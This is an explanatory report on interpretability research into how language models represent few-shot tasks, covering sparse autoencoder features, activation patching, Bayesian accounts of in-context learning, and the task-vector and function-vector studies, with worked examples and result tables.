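# Do language models have features for patterns to continue? How few-shot learning is represented and how such features are found

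## What are few-shot learning and features in a language model?

Few-shot learning is a language model's ability to do a task after reading a few solved examples, without further training. A large model given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" will most likely continue with "slow", without being told to give opposites. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) uses these same pairs as an illustration. One proposed explanation is that the examples activate a *feature*, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the pattern, and that this feature then leads the model to continue it.

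### Prompts and next-token prediction

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose the prompt above splits into ten tokens, one for each word, arrow and comma. After the last arrow, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce longer answers. During training, developers adjust the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge amount of text. After training, the weights stay fixed.

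In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed how much a model can do with its weights frozen. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, a *few-shot prompt*, which consists of solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Their zero-shot prompts still included an instruction in plain English. Research on the mechanism of few-shot learning often omits the instruction too, so in this report a *zero-shot prompt* is the new case alone, such as "fast →".

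Few-shot learning is a kind of *in-context learning*, which means doing a task from information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. "Learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. For opposites, recognition seems much more likely, since ordinary text is full of them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Bayesian inference and gradient descent among the other descriptions theorists have tried. On the Bayesian view, the examples make one task more probable than the alternatives, while on the gradient descent view, the model's computation imitates a step of training.

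The bare prompt "fast →" could reasonably continue with "slow", "quick", "faster" or the French "rapide". Adding two solved pairs makes clear which is wanted, but the model processes both prompts with the same weights. The difference that the examples make must therefore be in the model's *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

### Where information can move

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a stored code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of *attention heads* and a small network called an *MLP* (or feedforward network). Each of these components takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

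The running total at a position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Leaving out some rescaling, its final state is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \text{all attention outputs} + \text{all MLP outputs}$$

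The model turns the final state at the last position into the probabilities for the next token.

Only the attention heads can carry information from one position to another. An MLP works on the vector at its own position and has no access to the rest. A head at position $i$ computes a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, its output is

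$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much the head takes from each position $j$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information it takes from the vector there and in what form it outputs that information.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, and so no attention heads, which has to predict the next token from the present one alone. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". On the antonym prompt, such a model would have to predict from the last arrow alone. It couldn't use the word "fast" or the two pairs before it, and adding MLPs wouldn't help. In a real model, then, attention has to bring to the last arrow both the word to transform and something that depends on the earlier pairs.

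Heads can also change the information they move. The forum post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports that models of several sizes and designs have heads whose $W_{OV}$ maps "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". These heads may therefore do part of the computation of an opposite as they move information.

### Features as directions

People can't interpret a vector of several thousand numbers directly, so researchers look for smaller parts that they can interpret. The network's individual units, called neurons, are mostly a poor choice because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

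A *feature*, in the sense that matters here, is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the text or of the computation. The classic illustration comes from older work on word vectors, which Ferrando and colleagues recount. Subtract the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid", add the result to the vector for "France", and you land close to "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" behaves like a direction meaning "capital of". Bricken and colleagues generalise the idea by writing an activation vector as a sum,

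$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active and $b$ is a constant vector.

This sum can have more directions than $x$ has numbers, which researchers call *superposition*. It can work because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and because only a few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere with each other.

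Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether features are real parts of the model or a convenient way of describing it afterwards. The answer affects what anyone can claim about patterns. If features are only a description, then finding one for opposites shows that the activations can be summarized neatly in those terms, but not that the model computes with that feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

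Nobody hands the researcher a list of directions. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small separate network that learns one by rewriting a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, and latents are the usual candidates for features. (Many papers simply call them features.)

The SAE works in two steps. Its encoder gives every latent a strength, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

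$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so a latent is either off or positively active. The SAE learns the encoder weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train them to make this quantity small, on average over many activations:

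$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\|d_i\|$$

The first term punishes a bad reconstruction. The second punishes activity, and so pushes most latents to zero.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The encoder computes $f_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $f_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $f_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, and $c$ is zero.

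| Activation | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 0 | 3 | (4, 3) |

The SAE reconstructs the first three rows exactly, each from a single latent, but reconstructs the last with a squared error of 2. The third row also shows the effect of the penalty, the second term of the loss. The sum 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) gives (2, 2) too, but its penalty is 4, compared with 2 × √2, or about 2.8, for the third latent alone. Training therefore favors the third latent. This is a result of how the SAE is trained, and we can't tell from the activation itself whether the model was using one combined feature or two separate ones.

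Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The size of an SAE's dictionary also affects how specific its latents are. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them, so a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding feature.

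A latent comes out of training as a number in a list, without a name. To guess what it stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. Templeton and colleagues did this with the top 20 texts for each latent, then tried to disprove their guess. One latent activated on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in a Python program but not on typos in English prose, which suggested that it didn't represent typos in general. It also activated on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, so they labelled it "code error".

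Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so language models write many of the labels. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* outlines a procedure in which one model reads texts with their activations and proposes a short label, and another tries to predict the activations on further text from the label alone. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes applying this procedure to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 got a label that scored 0.8 or better. Templeton and colleagues found latents considerably easier to label than neurons. Still, a label based on a latent's strongest activations describes its weaker ones less well. For example, their latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

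### From firing to causing

A latent that fires on every antonym prompt and on nothing else might make the model produce opposites, or it might be a by-product that no later layer uses. Ferrando and colleagues make this point about *probes*, which are classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is there but gives no evidence that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

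*Steering* means adding a vector $d$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations while the model runs, so that $x' = x + \alpha d$. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They also steered with the code-error latent. Turning it up on a program without bugs made the model produce a false error message, and setting it strongly negative on a program with a bug made the model predict the output of the correct program. So the latent can control behaviour as well as respond to bugs. However, the model never reaches ten times the maximum on its own, and a direction that can force a behaviour at that strength may not be what normally produces it.

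*Ablation* instead removes a latent's contribution. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", to which the answer is Sacramento. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much Sacramento's lead over Albany fell. The five latents with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, removing the California or Los Angeles latent made little difference, as it should. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it is a good warning against assuming that the most active latents are the ones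 that cause the output.

Ablating a component by setting it to zero can put the network in a state unlike any that occurs in normal use, so some researchers instead substitute the component's average value over other prompts, or its value on one other prompt. Later components also sometimes compensate for its absence, so a small effect doesn't show that the ablated component was doing nothing.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one that leads the model to predict "Italy" and one that leads it to predict "France". Copy the output of one MLP from the France run into the Italy run, let the later layers carry on from there, and the prediction flips to "France". The size of the effect is the difference between the patched and the unpatched run on some measure $m$, such as the probability of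 the right answer:

$$m(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')) - m(x)$$

Here $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ the one copied in. For few-shot learning the natural experiment is to copy the activation at the last arrow from the full antonym prompt into a run on a bare new word. But a whole activation brings everything with it, including whatever the model had already worked out about "fast" and "slow". To test a single feature, researchers can swap only the part that lies along its direction $u$ (of length one) and leave the rest of the vector alone:

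$$x_{\text{patched}} = x - (x \cdot u)\,u + (x' \cdot u)\,u$$

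## What would it mean for a feature to encode a pattern to continue?

Before swapping activations along a direction, a researcher needs a claim about what that direction represents. For few-shot prompts, the proposal is that it is a *pattern feature*, meaning that it represents the pattern and causes the model to continue it. People can mean at least three different things by the term, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

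### Three things the proposal could mean

The weakest version is a *general pattern signal*, a feature that indicates that some pattern is under way but not which one. It would be equally active on "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and "cat → cats, dog → dogs, bird →". Such a feature could be useful, for instance by making later layers draw more on the earlier examples. But because it is the same in both cases, something else would have to represent the rule that leads the model to "slow" in one and "birds" in the other.

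A *known-rule feature* represents one rule, such as "give the opposite". It would be active on the antonym prompt and on "north → south, early → late, rich →", but not on the plurals. If the model uses such a feature, it learned the rule during training, and the examples only activate the feature.

The most ambitious version is a *new-rule feature*, which stands for a rule that was absent from the model's training data and that the model assembles while processing the prompt. In the invented prompt "hot → cold 3, big → small 3, quiet → loud 5, fast →", each word is followed by its opposite and then by the number of letters in the first word, so the answer is "slow 4". Little training text is likely to follow this rule, so a model that answers correctly probably didn't recall the whole rule from training.

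Even then, a right answer wouldn't show that one feature represents the whole rule. The model could have one feature for opposites and another for counting letters, both active at once. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make this harder to settle, because an SAE's dictionary is fixed once training ends. A rule that first appears in a prompt is unlikely to have its own dictionary entry, so an SAE could at most show an unusual combination of existing entries. Whether that combination counts as "a feature for the pattern" is partly a matter of definition.

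### Where the idea came from

The idea doesn't seem to have a single founding paper. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) made a related argument early on. It argued that GPT-3 often doesn't learn a task from the examples in its prompt, and that their main function is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". The evidence was that well-written prompts without examples could match or beat few-shot prompts, which supports the claim only indirectly. The paper used "space" figuratively, and its argument didn't require a task to be a direction in the activations.

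Later the same year, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) described task selection mathematically. Its theory has a variable for the task, called a concept, but it too does not specify where in a network that variable might be.

Around January 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published a series of forum posts listing open problems in understanding how models work internally. The accompanying *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* includes "What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?" and rates its difficulty C–D, on a scale where beginners' problems get an A. The entry just above it proposes reverse-engineering "pattern matching heads" in two open models, GPT-J or GPT-NeoX. Nanda thought of these as fancier versions of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current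 token and predict what followed it. So the list pointed towards attention heads at least as much as towards features. The column for existing work is blank for both entries, although volunteers were still adding notes elsewhere in the spreadsheet in 2025. The blanks probably reflect the spreadsheet's upkeep more than the state of the research.

By 2025 the proposal was explicit. Kharlapenko and colleagues, including Nanda, reported that some SAE features encode the model's knowledge of which task to execute, and that adding these features' directions causes the model to do that task zero-shot. This is a claim about known-rule features.

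### Few-shot learning as inference over rules

Suppose that every document the model trained on follows some hidden concept. Xie and colleagues give the example of short biographies, which typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next token well, the model has to work out from the text so far which concept applies. A few-shot prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" then gives the model the same problem, and the answer "Polish" follows once it has settled on the right concept. In symbols,

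$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model averages the predictions implied by each concept, weighting each prediction by how probable its concept is given the prompt. More examples shift the weight towards the concept that fits them.

An invented case with only two rules shows how quickly this can happen. The antonym rule has a prior probability of 0.01, and it gives the answer in each example a probability of 0.5. (It isn't 1, because a word can have several opposites.) A looser rule, something like "write a related word", has a prior of 0.99 and gives each of those answers a probability of 0.05. After $n$ examples, Bayes' rule gives

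$$p(\text{antonym} \mid n) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5^n}{0.01 \times 0.5^n + 0.99 \times 0.05^n}$$

If the two rules also give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 to "slow" as the answer to "fast →", we can compute the prediction as well.

| Examples seen | Probability of the antonym rule | Probability of "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% |

Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the antonym rule by ten. This adds a constant to the log odds, so a model could in principle track them by adding the same amount to a running total for every example that fits. The residual stream is a running total, which makes this hypothesis attractive to anyone looking for pattern features. But it is still only a hypothesis, and the equation would hold equally well for a model that tracked the odds in some other way.

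Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks like $\exp(n\,r)$, where $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the invented case, $r = \ln(0.05/0.5) \approx -2.3$. The proof is hard because few-shot prompts don't look like the training text. Biographies seldom jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps are misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues show that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the jumps add error.

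They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept. It also failed when the text contained random transitions between tokens, so seeing varied sequences wasn't enough. Prompts built from five concepts absent from training failed too.

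That last failure matters for the pattern feature. The theory assumes that the right concept was in the training data, so it can explain how examples select a known rule but explains little about how a model handles a new one. Xie and colleagues suggest a partial solution: if a concept splits into parts, a model might handle a combination it never saw, much as with "slow 4" above. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), which credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning, also describes later work in which transformers mimicked a Bayesian predictor and generalised to kinds of function they hadn't met in training. Five artificial concepts may be too few for a network to learn how to handle a sixth.

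The experiments also included LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time through a running memory. In the setting with 50 different tokens, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy with 64 examples, compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer. If two such different designs behave the same way, we can infer very little about the mechanism from behaviour alone. A network could produce the right mixture of predictions without any single direction that represents the probability of a rule.

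It is also not settled that large language models are Bayesian in the strict sense. The order of the examples makes no difference in the table above, but in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10–40%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from 2024 on both sides, including a finding that language models violate the *martingale property*. Roughly, a learner has this property if its forecasts don't drift in a predictable direction as it reads further examples drawn from those forecasts. I wouldn't count the violation against pattern features, since a feature could track the evidence for a rule imperfectly.

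### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, looked for a way to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is selecting a rule it already has. They distinguish *task recognition*, in which the model identifies a task from the examples and then applies what it learned in training, from *task learning*, in which it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. If a model only recognises the task, its answer can depend on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired.

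$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

A prompt full of film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" is recognisably about sentiment even if half the marks are wrong. Pan and colleagues therefore compared ordinary prompts with two altered kinds. The first had random labels, so the examples could only help a model recognise the task. The second replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every test case, and removed all wording that described the task. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets.

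With random labels, models still beat chance, and the smallest GPT-3 model did so by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. Scores stayed roughly flat as models grew or prompts got longer. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw, while large models improved steeply with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones, but the largest LLaMA model fell short of that. For all GPT-3 sizes, the gains were smaller on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

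So large models do something that neither recognition in the narrow sense nor a single "classify by sentiment" feature can explain. It is less clear whether they assemble a new rule. Pan and colleagues concede that the model may map the new labels back to concepts it already has, which would make task learning "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". To follow the new rule "write 1 for a good review", the model needs only to connect a digit to the distinction it already has between good and bad reviews.

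There is some evidence that the two abilities are distinct. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. A feature found in a recognition task may therefore not explain few-shot learning in general.

Prompts made of random tokens keep a model from relying on most of what it already knows. In one task from *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains lines such as "40 ids node → ids" and "Tim crane yes → crane", and the model has to copy the word at the same position from a new line. Across the paper's tasks, models from the Pythia family could follow patterns in random tokens, which they can't have memorised. However, they did worse when the tokens were rare, whereas a fully abstract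 rule would work equally well with any tokens. The rule also isn't necessarily new just because the tokens are, since "copy the middle item" may be quite familiar to a model that has never seen those particular words together.

### Six tests

The tests below work best for a known-rule feature. A general pattern signal needs a different standard on the second and fourth tests, because it should be active whatever the rule is, and adding it to a bare word can't determine which answer is right.

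1. The feature is active where the continuation is due. On the antonym prompt, that is the last arrow, where the model predicts "slow". If a latent is active only on "cold" and "small", it may detect completed pairs, but something else must be producing the answer.

2. It is the same for different items and formats. Researchers can replace the words, use colons instead of arrows, or switch to another language. A latent that disappears when the arrows do, or that is just as active on "cat → cats", represents the layout of the prompt. A latent that is active for temperatures but not for sizes is too narrow.

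3. It strengthens with consistent examples. It should also weaken when a pair breaks the rule, as in "big → large". An increase that is just as large for randomly matched pairs would count against the proposal, since the feature would then be tracking the length of the prompt. A flat line is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues found that recognition barely improves with more examples, and for a very familiar rule a single example may be enough.

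4. Adding it without examples produces the continuation. Steering with it on "fast →" should make "slow" more likely, and the same should hold for the opposites of many other words. No effect would count against the proposal. So would a rise in "slow" whatever the input, because the direction would then carry one answer and no rule. A random direction of the same length is a sensible control.

5. Removing it stops the continuation. If the model answers the full antonym prompt just as well without the feature, then it doesn't depend on the feature there, unless other components have made up for the loss. The damage also has to be specific: if plurals suffer equally, the ablation has probably broken something more general. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of Google's Gemma-2 2B model, summarises earlier work on task representations as having found both effects, with erasure preventing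 in-context learning and patching the representation in elsewhere triggering the task. Much of that work concerns task and function vectors, which are whole vectors extracted from few-shot runs and may contain many features.

6. It works for new patterns. Here researchers need a rule that training is very unlikely to have supplied, and one that the model does in fact continue correctly; otherwise there is nothing to explain. The bad result for the proposal would be a correct continuation with no feature, or combination of features, that passes the other five tests. Known-rule features could still exist, but the model would have some other way of continuing patterns as well.

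## How is a demonstrated task located in a model's activations?

If an activation taken from the antonym prompt made a model continue "fast →" with "slow" without any examples, that would be direct evidence that the model had stored the task in a reusable form. Two groups published ways of finding such activations in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the model's whole state at the last arrow into a new run. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added up the outputs of a few attention heads.

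### Copying the state at the arrow

Hendel and colleagues proposed that few-shot learning divides into two stages. If $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the new word, then

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Stage $\mathcal{A}$ compresses the examples into one vector $\theta$, the *task vector*, and stage $f$ uses that vector to transform the new word. The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee this division, because attention heads have access to the examples and the new word at every layer. A model could compare "fast" directly with "hot" and "big" without ever summarising the examples.

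Their guess was that the first $L$ layers build $\theta$ at the last arrow and the remaining layers apply it. An ordinary run can't test this, since the state at the arrow may already contain information about "fast", and the later layers can still draw on the examples. The method removes both possibilities. On the antonym prompt it works as follows:

1. Swap the new word for a dummy, giving "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", and run the model.
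2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Run the model on "fast →" alone.
4. At layer $L$, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with $\theta$, and let the remaining layers finish.

The run that produced $\theta$ did not include "fast", and the run that gives the answer does not include the examples. So if adding the vector makes "slow" much more likely, the later layers must be combining a rule in $\theta$ with the word "fast", which attention heads can still read from its own position. If $\theta$ mainly held the answer for the dummy word, the model would answer "short" instead. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query to keep it out of $\theta$, but that worked poorly.

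They tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights (three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J) on 18 tasks with one-token answers, choosing $L$ on separate development data. Averaged over tasks, the patched runs kept around 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, while the new word alone gave only 10–20% accuracy. The results for LLaMA 13B varied considerably between tasks.

| Task | New word alone | With task vector | Few-shot prompt |
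|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Lowercase to uppercase letter | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |

Antonyms are a fairly lenient test. LLaMA 30B produced the opposite 37% of the time from the word alone, so some of the vector's apparent success would have occurred without it. The uppercase task is a better test because the model never did it when given only the input. Some vectors clearly failed. In the smallest Pythia model, the vector for translating English into Spanish gave 26% accuracy, compared with 76% for the examples themselves.

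Hendel and colleagues also tested prompts that kept the examples but inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the inserted vector was for "-ing" forms, LLaMA wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the inserted vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers mostly follow the state at the arrow, even when the examples are available. This is stronger evidence than the zero-shot test alone because it tests what the model uses when the prompt contains examples.

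### Averaging over many prompts

A state from one prompt contains a good deal besides the task, including traces of the dummy word. Todd and colleagues tried to remove these by averaging the state at the last token over a set $P_t$ of prompts for the same task $t$:

$$\bar{h}^t_\ell = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p)$$

Averaging the states across prompts should roughly cancel the words that differ and leave whatever the prompts share. This average was then added to the state in a zero-shot run, without overwriting anything. In GPT-J, adding the antonym average at layer 12 produced the right opposite for 24.3% of new words, well below what Hendel and colleagues got by overwriting. One likely reason is that antonym prompts share a layout and a final token as well as a task, so the average includes all three. Adding it to a run that ends in the same token then duplicates some of what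 was already there.

### Scoring the attention heads

Information about the examples must reach the last token through attention heads, so Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that carry it. Their prompts used a "Q:" and "A:" layout instead of arrows, but the antonym prompt can be used in their place to explain the method.

They began by running the model on 100 prompts per task, each with ten correct examples, and recording what every head added to the residual stream at the last token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the average output is

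$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next they shuffled the answers. In "hot → small, big → cold, fast →", the words are the same but the pairs no longer show opposites, so "slow" becomes less likely. While the model processed this shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, they replaced the output of a single head with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered:

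$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = P(\text{slow} \mid \tilde{p},\; a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}) - P(\text{slow} \mid \tilde{p})$$

CIE stands for *causal indirect effect*. If replacing one head raised the probability of "slow" from 5% to 9%, to invent some numbers, its score on this prompt would be 0.04. Averaging the scores over shuffled prompts and then over all tasks gives each head's average indirect effect:

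$$\text{AIE}(\text{head}) = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\;\; \underset{\text{shuffled prompts}}{\text{mean}}\;\; \text{CIE}(\text{head} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The effects are small. The best head in GPT-J scored about 0.053, so no single head restores the task. But heads write to the residual stream by addition, which makes it natural to add their average outputs together. The sum over the highest-scoring heads is the *function vector*:

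$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\, \in\, \text{top heads}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

They used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, because adding more helped little on most tasks, and 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120. They used the same heads for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and plurals differ only in those heads' average outputs. On few-shot prompts, the heads attend mostly to the example answers, such as "cold" and "small". Three of GPT-J's ten also behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

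To test the vector on "fast →", they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J), so that $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$. A trial counted as correct only if the right answer was the model's top choice. They included only cases that the model got right with ten examples, so the percentages below, averaged over six tasks, measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector recovers.

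| Model and intervention | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, averaged state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, no vector | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, no vector | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

In GPT-J, the function vector recovered 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for the past tense. It averaged 46.1% on another 34 tasks. It had little effect on a few, including synonyms and judging the sentiment of film reviews.

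GPT-J's function vector recovers nine-tenths of the model's few-shot ability when the prompt contains shuffled examples, but little more than half when it contains none. Shuffled examples help because, although they don't demonstrate the rule, they still show the model what layout to follow and what sort of answer to give. The vector is therefore not a complete substitute for the few-shot examples, at least in GPT-J. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) later defined a successful vector as one that beats the zero-shot run and also comes close to few-shot accuracy. GPT-J's vectors clearly meet the first requirement but not the second, whereas those of Llama 2 70B come much nearer to meeting both.

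### Why the layer matters

All seven models that Hendel and colleagues tested did best when the vector was inserted at an intermediate layer. A state copied from one of the earliest layers works less well because it carries little information about the examples, which attention heads have yet to bring to the arrow. Near the end, most of the layers that could apply the rule to "fast" have already run, and the copied state may hold an answer for the dummy word.

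Only the second of these difficulties can affect a function vector, because Todd and colleagues add the same vector whichever layer they choose. Even so, the vector works best when added at early and middle layers and has almost no effect at late ones. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy falls sharply when the vector is added after layer 48. The residual stream carries an added vector forward to the output, so a vector that only made certain words more likely should work at least as well near the end. Its failure there suggests that it works by changing what later layers compute.

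Antonyms give a neat argument for the same conclusion. Imagine that the antonym vector $v$ were a fixed shift from each word to its opposite, like the "capital of" direction in word vectors. Then

$$\text{fast} + v = \text{slow} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{slow} + v = \text{fast}, \quad\text{so}\quad 2v = 0$$

A single function vector leads GPT-J to produce many different opposites. A fixed shift can't do this alone, because a shift that turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot" would have to be zero, and so would change neither word. Some later component must therefore respond to the vector and the word together. Attention heads that map "hot" to "cold" would be natural candidates.

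### Relations that the model computes by adding a vector

For other tasks, a fixed shift may be much of what the model does. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) followed GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, as it answered "What is the capital of Poland?" after one solved example. The paper used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to see which words the model would predict from it. The top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19.

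The MLP in layer 19 caused the switch. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector it had added when the model answered a question about Poland. They then gave the model a meaningless sequence that repeated "table mug free China" and replaced the MLP outputs in the last few layers with the saved vector. The sequence primed the model to say "China" and contained no hint about capitals, but the model's top prediction became "Beijing", so the vector had worked as a "capital of" operation on another country.

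Across the test countries, the vector made the right capital the top word in 21.3% of cases and had no real effect in about 37%. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases and one for the past tense in 7.8%, though the right answer usually rose in the rankings even when it didn't come first. In GPT-J, only the capitalising vector worked strongly. The model also didn't seem to use this mechanism for relations where several inputs share an answer, such as countries and their official languages.

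These vectors act near the end of the model, where function vectors have almost no effect. The two findings fit together if a function vector influences which operation the model will perform, and a late MLP then carries out simple operations by adding a shift. Merullo and colleagues didn't test that link, but their evidence shows that a vector which reliably changes one kind of word into another can be the result of having recognised a task. So the layer at which a vector works is important when judging whether it represents the pattern.

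### Adding and subtracting tasks

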